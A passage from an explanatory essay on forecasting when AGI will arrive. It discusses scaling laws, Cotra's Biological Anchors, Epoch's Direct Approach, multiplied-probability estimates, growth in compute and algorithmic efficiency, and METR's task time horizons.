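1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The compute for a training run is about 6 × N × D, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs about a hundred times the compute. Its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the token that came next a probability of about 14% (*e*^−1.94, a geometric average). At 1.81 the probability is about 16%, and at the floor of 1.69 it is about 18%. A hundredfold increase in compute removes half of the avoidable loss and raises the typical probability by two percentage points. The equation does not show what else the larger model could do, if anything, as a result.

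Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later re-estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, fitted the same equation again, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants also agree better with the rest of Hoffmann's paper. They imply training on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the old ones implied about 70.

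With the new constants, the two predictions become 1.97 and 1.89. These changes are small, but the new constants greatly change the estimate of how long it will take to reach a particular loss. If model size and data grow in step from Chinchilla's level, reaching a loss of 1.85 requires about 18 times Chinchilla's compute under the old constants and about 6,500 times under the new ones. If compute doubled twice a year, that would take about two years under the old constants and more than six under the new ones. A loss of 1.80 requires about 220 times Chinchilla's compute under the old constants, but it is below the floor under the new ones, so no amount of compute can reach it. Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor a standard error of 0.03, so the experiments can't settle whether 1.80 is attainable.

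### Extending the curve

A scaling law is most reliable within the range of models used to fit it, but forecasters need to apply it outside that range. The usual fitting method, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes in detail, searches for the equation's five constants from 4,500 combinations of starting guesses and keeps the best result. This makes it less likely that the search misses the best constants, but it can't guarantee that the equation has the right form.

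Two equations can fit the same experiments almost equally well but predict different results for larger ones. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann's equation explained 99.5% of the variation in the fitted data and a rival explained 99.8%. On larger models, the rival's error was about a third as large, though at the farthest distance the two errors were nearly the same. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that Hoffmann's equation predicts less well as the compute gap between the fitted models and the target grows. In Hoffmann's own data, the best achievable loss bends slightly as models grow, and projections from the smallest models differ from those based on the largest.

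Developers also have reasons to depart from the formula. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer, because each answer will cost less. A forecaster who knows the company's compute but not this choice will get the model's loss wrong.

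Scaling laws are still useful to an engineer, who can use them to judge fairly well whether the next run, ten times larger, is going roughly to plan. But someone forecasting AGI doesn't know how far they would have to extend the curve to reach it.

### Why loss might follow a power law

A theory that explained the power law could show how far to trust it. Kaplan and colleagues admitted in 2020 that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and so found it hard to know when the laws would hold. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, most of which start from some regularity in the data.

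One explanation for scaling laws is based on the dimension of the data. A photograph has millions of pixels, but photographs of faces vary in far fewer ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. In mathematical terms, the faces lie near a surface, or manifold, with a modest number of dimensions *d*. A network can approximate a function on this surface by dividing it into patches and using a simple rule on each. Halving the width of the patches requires twice as many of them in one dimension but 1,024 times as many in ten. Error therefore falls as a power of the number of parameters, with a smaller exponent when there are more dimensions. In Sharma and Kaplan's version, the exponent is about 4/*d*.

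This is a proper mechanism, but it can predict an exponent only if *d* is already known. Calculating *d* from the measured exponents instead gives about 53 dimensions for Kaplan's model-size exponent (0.076) and about 12 for Hoffmann's (0.34), though both teams studied ordinary text. The exponents come from different equations, only one of which includes a floor on the loss, so someone would first have to decide which exponent the theory should explain.

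In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed another explanation, that models learn many separate skills, starting with those that lower the loss most. Some skills, such as putting a full stop at the end of a sentence, are needed constantly, and others hardly ever. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill is needed in proportion to 1/*k*². After a model has learned the first *n* skills, its remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, because the terms for the unlearned skills add up to about that much. If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss follows a power law. A model can learn each skill abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly. Mathematicians have proved versions of this for simplified networks and tasks. For real text, nobody has an independent list of the skills and how often each is needed, so researchers again have to estimate the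 exponent from the loss curve it was meant to predict.

Evidence also suggests that neither explanation is complete. Some researchers have found that loss follows a power law even when models are trained on artificial data that contains none, and others think the exponents depend partly on the network and the training method. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that we "still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

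*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), is the best attempt so far. They consider a model limited by its training data, not by its size or compute. Their argument has three steps.

1. Words that stand close together are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance. At a distance of *n* tokens its strength is about *n*^−β. (This β describes the text and has nothing to do with Hoffmann's.)
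2. With *P* tokens of training data, random noise in the measured relations is about *P*^−1/2. A model can learn a relation only if it stands out from the noise, so the model can make use of context up to about *P*^(1/(2β)) tokens back.
3. Longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as *n*^−γ. Putting in the distance from the second step gives an avoidable loss of about *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

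The exponent is therefore γ/(2β), and both γ and β can be measured. The predicted exponent was 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models from scratch on increasingly large subsets of each collection, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates.

This is an advance because nobody adjusted the formula to match the loss curves, but it has limits. Estimating γ required training models on the same text, so the prediction doesn't come entirely from counting words. The experiments reached only a few tens of tokens back, whereas commercial models handle contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In the Wikipedia articles, relations between words also decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the exponent could change once a model has enough data to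 use words further back.

A small error in an exponent makes a large difference to a forecast. With an exponent of 0.141, halving the avoidable loss takes about 140 times as much data, but the stated uncertainty of ±0.025 means the multiple could be anywhere from about 65 to 390.

Simon and colleagues expect that theorists can solve their list of open problems, including the prediction of exponents, in the next decade. They note that Kepler and Boyle found their laws before anyone could explain them, and that researchers can record every number inside a neural network, while most sciences cannot observe their subject so completely. Sceptics reply that able people have been looking for a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that the most informative systems to study are only a few years old. That seems a fair reason to keep looking, but it does not show that the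 theory is close.

### From loss to ability

People would value an AGI for what it can do, not for its low loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in a model's abilities. They compared it to economic growth, where the particular technologies behind the growth can't be identified from the smooth total.

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are routine. The key step in a mathematical proof may take up ten tokens in a thousand. If a new model's loss falls by one unit on each of those ten and doesn't change on the rest, its average loss falls by 0.01. Another model could get the same reduction by predicting punctuation slightly better.

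A fall in loss can improve some abilities much more than others. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 categories that Hoffmann and colleagues compared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Yet it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic (33.3% against 35.7%). Differences this small may be due to chance, since each subject has a limited number of questions. But in college mathematics both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the lower loss had not produced any clear ability there.

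*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that therefore could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities arrive this way, accuracy could stay near zero for years and give forecasters no warning of the rise.

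Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
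|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The values in the left column can rise steadily while those in the right column stay near zero and then jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became gradual increases.

They were right about the scoring, but that solves only part of the forecaster's problem, because a bank needs all ten digits to be correct. The gradual measure helps if forecasters identify it in advance and know how it relates to success on the whole task, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for running a clinical trial. The skills theory also allows for abilities that appear abruptly however they are scored. The dispute therefore neither establishes that abilities are unpredictable nor provides a general way to predict them.

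Later work has had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data on how task scores change with scale and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setup could change the pattern altogether. A forecaster can select tasks with predictable trends, but those tasks may not represent the work an AGI would have to do.

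### Training by trial and error, and longer thinking

Hoffmann's equation covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put a good deal of compute into two things the equation has no term for.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that as compute grew, success rates followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. With a stable training method, they could fit the curve to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and predict the rest (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). However, the curves for different methods levelled off at different heights. A forecaster can therefore use early results to estimate where today's method will level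 off, but that estimate is little help if a laboratory adopts a different method next year.

The second is the compute a model uses while answering. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published charts in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily each time the model's thinking compute was multiplied by the same factor. The ability of a model of fixed size and training therefore now depends on how much the user will pay for each answer. A definition of AGI that limits cost, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does, excludes performance that is too expensive, so a definition that ignores cost might be met years earlier.

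### The five pieces needed to derive a date

A forecaster who wanted to derive a date, as an astronomer derives the date of an eclipse, would need something like this: AGI arrives in the first year *t* for which

f(c(t) × e(t)) ≥ g*

Here c(t) is the compute available in year *t*, and e(t) is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute produces. The function f converts the two into a score for general ability, and g* is the score that counts as AGI. This simplest version omits data and the compute used for each answer, but it still needs five things, some of which are much more developed than others.

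A theory of dates would need **a measurable definition of general ability**, which partly exists. Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100 is one candidate, but different weights on its ten abilities would give a different history of progress. No one has fixed points for general ability like the melting and boiling points of water, which a physicist can use to check a thermometer.

A theory of dates would need a law that predicts broad ability from inputs. Such a law exists for loss, but only within one family of models and over a limited range. For broad ability, there are fitted trends but no accepted law. The theory that Simon and colleagues hope for would not fill this gap by itself. They compare it to physics, and they compare the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology, which they place farthest from their own subject. Understanding the physics of atoms has not enabled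 physicists to predict how people will perform on exams.

The least developed part of a theory of dates is **the level that counts as AGI**. Human-level loss is not a useful threshold, because Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that humans guessed the next token less accurately than even fairly small language models, which could not do a person's job. A threshold on an ability scale can be set by definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do at 100, but nobody knows how much compute it would take to reach it.

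A theory of dates would need a forecast of inputs, and this is the part with the best evidence. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in compute, which follow from the economics of hardware, to be among the few inputs to AGI forecasts with real predictive value. These trends still depend on investors' decisions and on data, and the amount of data required is uncertain. For a model with ten trillion parameters, one of Hoffmann's methods puts the recommended amount at 292 trillion tokens and another puts it at 1,425 trillion.

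A theory of dates would need a law for the discovery of better algorithms. Researchers can measure how efficiency improved in the past, but they have no theory of how fast it must improve next. Extrapolating the 2020 scaling laws would have missed the Chinchilla discovery, because those laws favored larger models trained on less data and Chinchilla found the opposite. Some discoveries could also save more than a fixed share of compute by raising the exponents in the scaling equation, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for such methods. If both exponents rose from 0.3 to 0.4, halving the avoidable loss would take about 32 times the compute instead of 100.

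A forecaster can fill each gap with an assumption, which is often reasonable if readers can see which parts are assumptions. The result is a conditional forecast that AGI will arrive around a certain date if it needs a certain amount of compute and efficiency keeps improving at a certain rate.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Algorithmic discoveries may be impossible for any theory to predict. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which no scientific method can predict. He reasoned that anyone who could say today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, his argument seems to rule out predicting its date scientifically.

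The usual reply is that people have forecast the rate of progress without knowing which inventions would produce it. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The trend held for decades, although Moore could not have described most of the methods that engineers would use to sustain it. In 1936 Theodore Wright had found that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed to build one fell by about 20%. Wright's law is a power law, like the scaling laws for loss, and it has worked fairly well for many other products.

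Given this reply, Popper's argument supports only a narrower conclusion, that nobody can state the content of a future discovery in advance. It does not rule out estimating how often discoveries will come, so it is compatible with Moore's law. Popper himself allowed for economic predictions of what will happen under given conditions.

A regular trend can also stop. In a Royal Society lecture in October 2025, reported by R&D World, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out." He is right that they are empirical. Moore's law was still useful, since a forecaster who relied on it in 1975 did well for a long time, but it contained no information about when it would end. Marcus also pointed to the disappointing launches of Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. These are weak evidence about a scaling law, since a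 product's quality depends on many things besides its training loss.

The harder question for forecasters is whether AGI resembles a field's total output of discoveries or a single invention. If a field has 100 open problems, each with a 2% chance of being solved in any given year, it should solve about 18 of them over ten years, give or take four. A forecaster can predict this with some confidence without understanding any of the solutions. At the same rate of discovery, the wait for one particular problem to be solved is much less predictable. The median is 34 years, with a 25% chance that it takes less than about 14 and a 25% chance that it takes more than 69.

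If AGI will come from thousands of small, interchangeable improvements, trends in efficiency are a sensible guide to when it will arrive. If it also needs one specific thing that no current method provides, trends in everything else are little help in predicting the date. Long-term memory, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, could be such a thing, or it could be another problem that engineers solve gradually. Forecasters can't use scaling laws to determine which it is.

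## Forecasts from the computing power AGI is thought to need

To use the waiting-time formula, a forecaster has to know how far compute still has to grow. Many have tried to find out by estimating how much compute AGI needs and projecting how much developers will be able to afford. They treat the requirement as constant and forecast that AGI will arrive in the year when developers can afford that much compute. Chip prices, budgets and past training runs provide plenty of data for the projection. Nobody has data on the requirement, so forecasters use a substitute, usually the human brain.

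### How much a brain computes

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a program would need to match the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because programs that detect edges and movement in images do a similar job. He then scaled his estimate up to the whole brain and got about 10^13 calculations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned in much the same way in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but used 10^16 calculations per second and predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029.

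Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One multiplies the number of connections between neurons by how often they carry a signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Another method uses the physical limit on how much the brain can compute with its power supply of about 20 watts, which gives an upper limit of around 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software.

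All these figures are for the computing speed needed to run a model. A developer also has to train the model, and a computer as fast as a brain can't achieve AGI without a program that makes it think like a brain.

### Cotra's Biological Anchors

The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* that in 2020 Open Philanthropy asked another of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, also called *Biological Anchors*, forecasts transformative AI, by which she meant a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition depends on the model's effects as well as its abilities, but she pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do.

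Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods in six ways, each based on a biological quantity. The table lists the six estimates with the medians and weights from a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. The last column is a separate calculation that starts from a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest publicly estimated runs of 2025, and assumes that compute grows fivefold a year while algorithms stay the same.

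| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Median FLOP | Weight | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% | 2 |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 8 |
| Genome | a network as fast as a brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% | 9 |
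| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 11 |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 15 |
| Evolution | all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 20 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that guesses the next word, but it might take months for one that plans a research project. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that her technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of the analysis, because many long tasks can be split into short ones. A model that has learned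 to write a good next sentence may be able to write an essay without training on whole essays.

A rough calculation shows where the medium-horizon figure comes from. Cotra allowed for a model about ten times the size of a brain, which would do 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. If it needs 22 trillion training examples and each lasts 32,000 seconds (the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale), training takes

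10^16 × 2.2 × 10^13 × 3.2 × 10^4 ≈ 7 × 10^33 FLOP

Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values and got about 3 × 10^34.

In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that training a model of this size on tasks that take days to months would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra therefore projected when such training would become affordable. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

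This gave an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the report, that the estimates were "very much in flux".

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She did so mainly because she now thought that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could help build the systems that did everything else. Such a model could be smaller and train on shorter tasks. Her estimate of the brain's computing power had not changed, so the roughly ten-year shift in her median came mostly from a different view of what the brain-sized model would have to do.

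### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra's upward adjustment to the lifetime anchor matters a great deal. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times as much. GPT-4 was not an AGI, so a human lifetime's worth of compute was not enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra had expected this. She raised the figure because engineers' designs usually start out less efficient than nature's, and because the unadjusted figure implied that some existing models should already have been transformative.

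For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP, 17 powers of ten above the bare lifetime figure. Compute that grows fivefold a year would close that gap in about 24 years. Alexander puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP in a later article, which is ten thousand times higher but would add less than six years. When compute grows exponentially, forecasters can be very unsure of the requirement and still disagree by only a couple of decades.

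But the growth has to continue, and getting from 5 × 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP takes a 200-trillion-fold increase. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, it falls about 300-fold in those twenty years. A developer that paid $100 million for the first run would then need about 7 × 10^19 dollars for the last, several hundred thousand times the world's annual output, so better algorithms would have to make up nearly all of the difference. The short wait for the evolution anchor therefore depends far more on the assumed growth rate than on any fact about evolution.

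### Whether brains constrain machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that a brain and an AI would use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected researchers to find better methods long before anyone could afford Cotra's training runs, which would make her date too late even if her calculations were right.

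The Chinchilla result shows that the analogy with the brain can be hard to apply. Cotra took the model's size from the brain and calculated the training data from the scaling laws of 2020. Under the 2022 Chinchilla laws, a brain-sized model needs more data and therefore more computing power, which moves the date later. But the same laws reduce the computing power needed to reach any given loss, which ought to move the date earlier. One reader, commenting on the *Two-year update*, argued that brains may be an especially poor guide here. An animal can double its experience only by living longer or taking in more each second, whereas a developer can often collect more text. Evolution may therefore have favoured big brains that learn from little data, and a much smaller model trained on far more data might do as well. Another reader replied that a larger model learns faster from the same data,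 and that this is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the report useful because it limits the range of plausible timelines. He argues that even if nobody can say which anchor is right, developers will probably reach some of the more extreme ones this century, and it would be surprising if none of them were enough. He considers the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning improves a model much faster than natural selection improves a species.

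Using the anchors as bounds is reasonable, but neither bound is firm. An artificial design might be more efficient than the brain, so the brain's computation is not a strict minimum. The evolution anchor may be too low as a maximum, because Cotra counted only the computation in animals' nervous systems. A developer repeating evolution would also have to simulate the environment in which the animals lived and competed, or find a substitute for it. If compute and efficiency keep growing, the anchors make it hard to be confident that AGI is more than a century away, but they are much less useful for judging whether it will arrive nearer 2030 or 2060.

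### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which estimates the computing power AGI needs from a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, instead of from comparisons with the brain. They reasoned that if a model can write a text as long as a scientific paper and nobody can tell the text from a scientist's work, the model can probably do the intellectual work involved.

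1. Take the avoidable part of the model's loss, L − E. When a perfect judge reads a text by a person, this is the average amount of evidence per token that a person wrote it and not the model.
2. The evidence adds up. To reach odds of ten to one the judge needs a total of ln 10, or about 2.3, and therefore about 2.3/(L − E) tokens.
3. Choose a length of text that should fool the judge, work out the loss this requires, and use a scaling law to find the compute.

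With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated, Chinchilla's avoidable loss is 0.157, so a perfect judge would need only about 15 tokens. Fooling a perfect judge for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a paper, would take about 5 × 10^39 FLOP if model size and data grew in proportion. If real judges need ten times as much text as a perfect judge, the requirement falls to about 10^34 FLOP, and if they need a hundred times as much, it falls to about 3 × 10^28. The estimate therefore varies by eleven orders of magnitude depending on how much text judges are assumed to need, which is nearly as wide a range as Cotra's anchors cover. With Hoffmann's original constants, the estimate for judges who need ten times as much text would be about 3 × 10^37 FLOP.

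Barnett and Besiroglu presented the result as a rough upper bound, since a model could do valuable research even if its style showed that a machine wrote it. That reasoning is fair, but the calculation extends a scaling law at least tens of thousands of times beyond the compute used to fit it, and up to 10^16 times for the perfect judge. It also assumes that a finished paper contains enough of the work behind it for a model to learn that work, though papers leave out most failed experiments.

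### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used estimates of compute in a very different way. They were entering an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a chance of between 10% and 45%. The contest's definition was AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and deployment on a large scale by 2043. They listed ten things that must all happen and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

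| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
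| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and gets 0.4%. The paper acknowledges that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even a confident-sounding 80% for each step would give a product of only 11%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The second condition is hard to meet in practice. Suppose cheap AGI and sufficient chip production each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25%. But if both depend only on whether AGI needs little compute, they happen together or not at all, and the chance of both is 50%. Someone who has assumed AGI is cheap to run should therefore assign a much higher probability to producing enough chips. Allyn-Feuer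 and Sanders say they made such adjustments, and that people would build factories faster than they do today if the world were on the way to AGI. They also adjusted in the other direction, because they think AGI would make war and regulation more likely. Correlation between the steps therefore does not necessarily make their estimate too low.

The choice of steps matters as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, so it doesn't require the step involving robots, and removing that step raises the product to 0.7%. A step is also unnecessary if AGI could be achieved without it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps general enough to cover different routes, except that they assume AGI will run on conventional chips.

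Much of the paper's pessimism comes from the estimated cost of running an AGI, which depends on how much computation the brain is thought to do. The paper puts this at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed and has rented for a few dollars an hour. If Carlsmith is right, hardware that met the $25 condition already existed. The paper's estimate implies that a single AGI would need at least 100,000 such chips. Raising the probability of this step from 16% to 80% would make the product 2%. If the chance of producing enough chips also rose to 90%, as it might if each AGI needed so few of them, the product would be about 4%. Leaving out the step about robots as well would make it 6.5%, which is still low but sixteen times the published answer.

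### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

Forecasters have much better evidence about the supply of compute than about how much AGI requires, but they have made large errors about supply too. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra expected effective compute, which is the amount of calculation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. By Epoch's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year, because compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient.

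Changing the assumed growth rate of effective compute can move the forecast by about nine years, even when the estimate of the brain stays the same. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is a hundred billion times larger. Effective compute would reach that anchor around 2040 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or around 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study of programs that classify photographs, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark like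 that one. Alexander thinks efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains.

The newer estimates are still uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, that range runs from a 380-fold improvement to a 17-million-fold one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the improvement since 2012 to the switch from an older type of network to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. If that is right, efficiency measured in the largest runs is partly a result of their size, and it would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. Forecasts that multiply the growth rates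 of compute and efficiency as if they were independent leave out this effect.

Estimates of growth in training compute differ less. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, cites a 2023 Epoch AI figure of 4.2-fold a year since 2010, compared with 3.6-fold in Alexander's comparison and fivefold in the table of anchors. Over ten years, fivefold annual growth gives about 27 times as much compute as 3.6-fold growth, which shifts the forecast date by roughly two years. The larger risk is that the trend changes. In 2018 OpenAI published a much faster growth rate, and Epoch AI later found signs that this trend was already breaking down at the time.

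Cotra's model treated important growth rates as fixed values, and Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this made its range of dates too narrow. Under the model, AGI had less than a 10% chance of arriving by the dates many forecasters now give as their medians. Forecasts of this kind have since moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates are now in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test such models as severely as climate models are tested.

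Alexander nonetheless sees the episode as encouraging, since correcting one or two inputs would have given a forecast that looks sensible today. He also points out that the extreme anchors had little effect on the median date. Cotra put 30% of the total weight below the medium-horizon anchor and 40% above it, so the middle of her distribution lies around that anchor, and using it alone would give nearly the same median. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects that the compute AGI requires is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can yet tell whether she did, because the true figure is still unknown. A corrected model that gives a date near 2030 agrees with current opinion, but that agreement doesn't show the date is right.

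The reply also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced her biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute required. His group, the AI Futures Project, now estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extrapolating from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, instead of by comparison with brains.

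## Forecasts from measured progress on tasks

Other forecasters measure what AI systems can do, plot the results against time and extend the line, without estimating how much compute AGI needs. Their preferred measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. METR introduced this measure in March 2025 and calls it the time horizon. Part of its appeal is that an hour of work is easier for most people to understand than a loss of 1.9.

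### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, describes a method that uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 16 hours.

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
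2. The model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and read the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the model's chance of success at each task length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

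One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours. If the first figure is exactly 16, *k* is about 0.84. The model would then succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks and 13% of tasks that take a person a month. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

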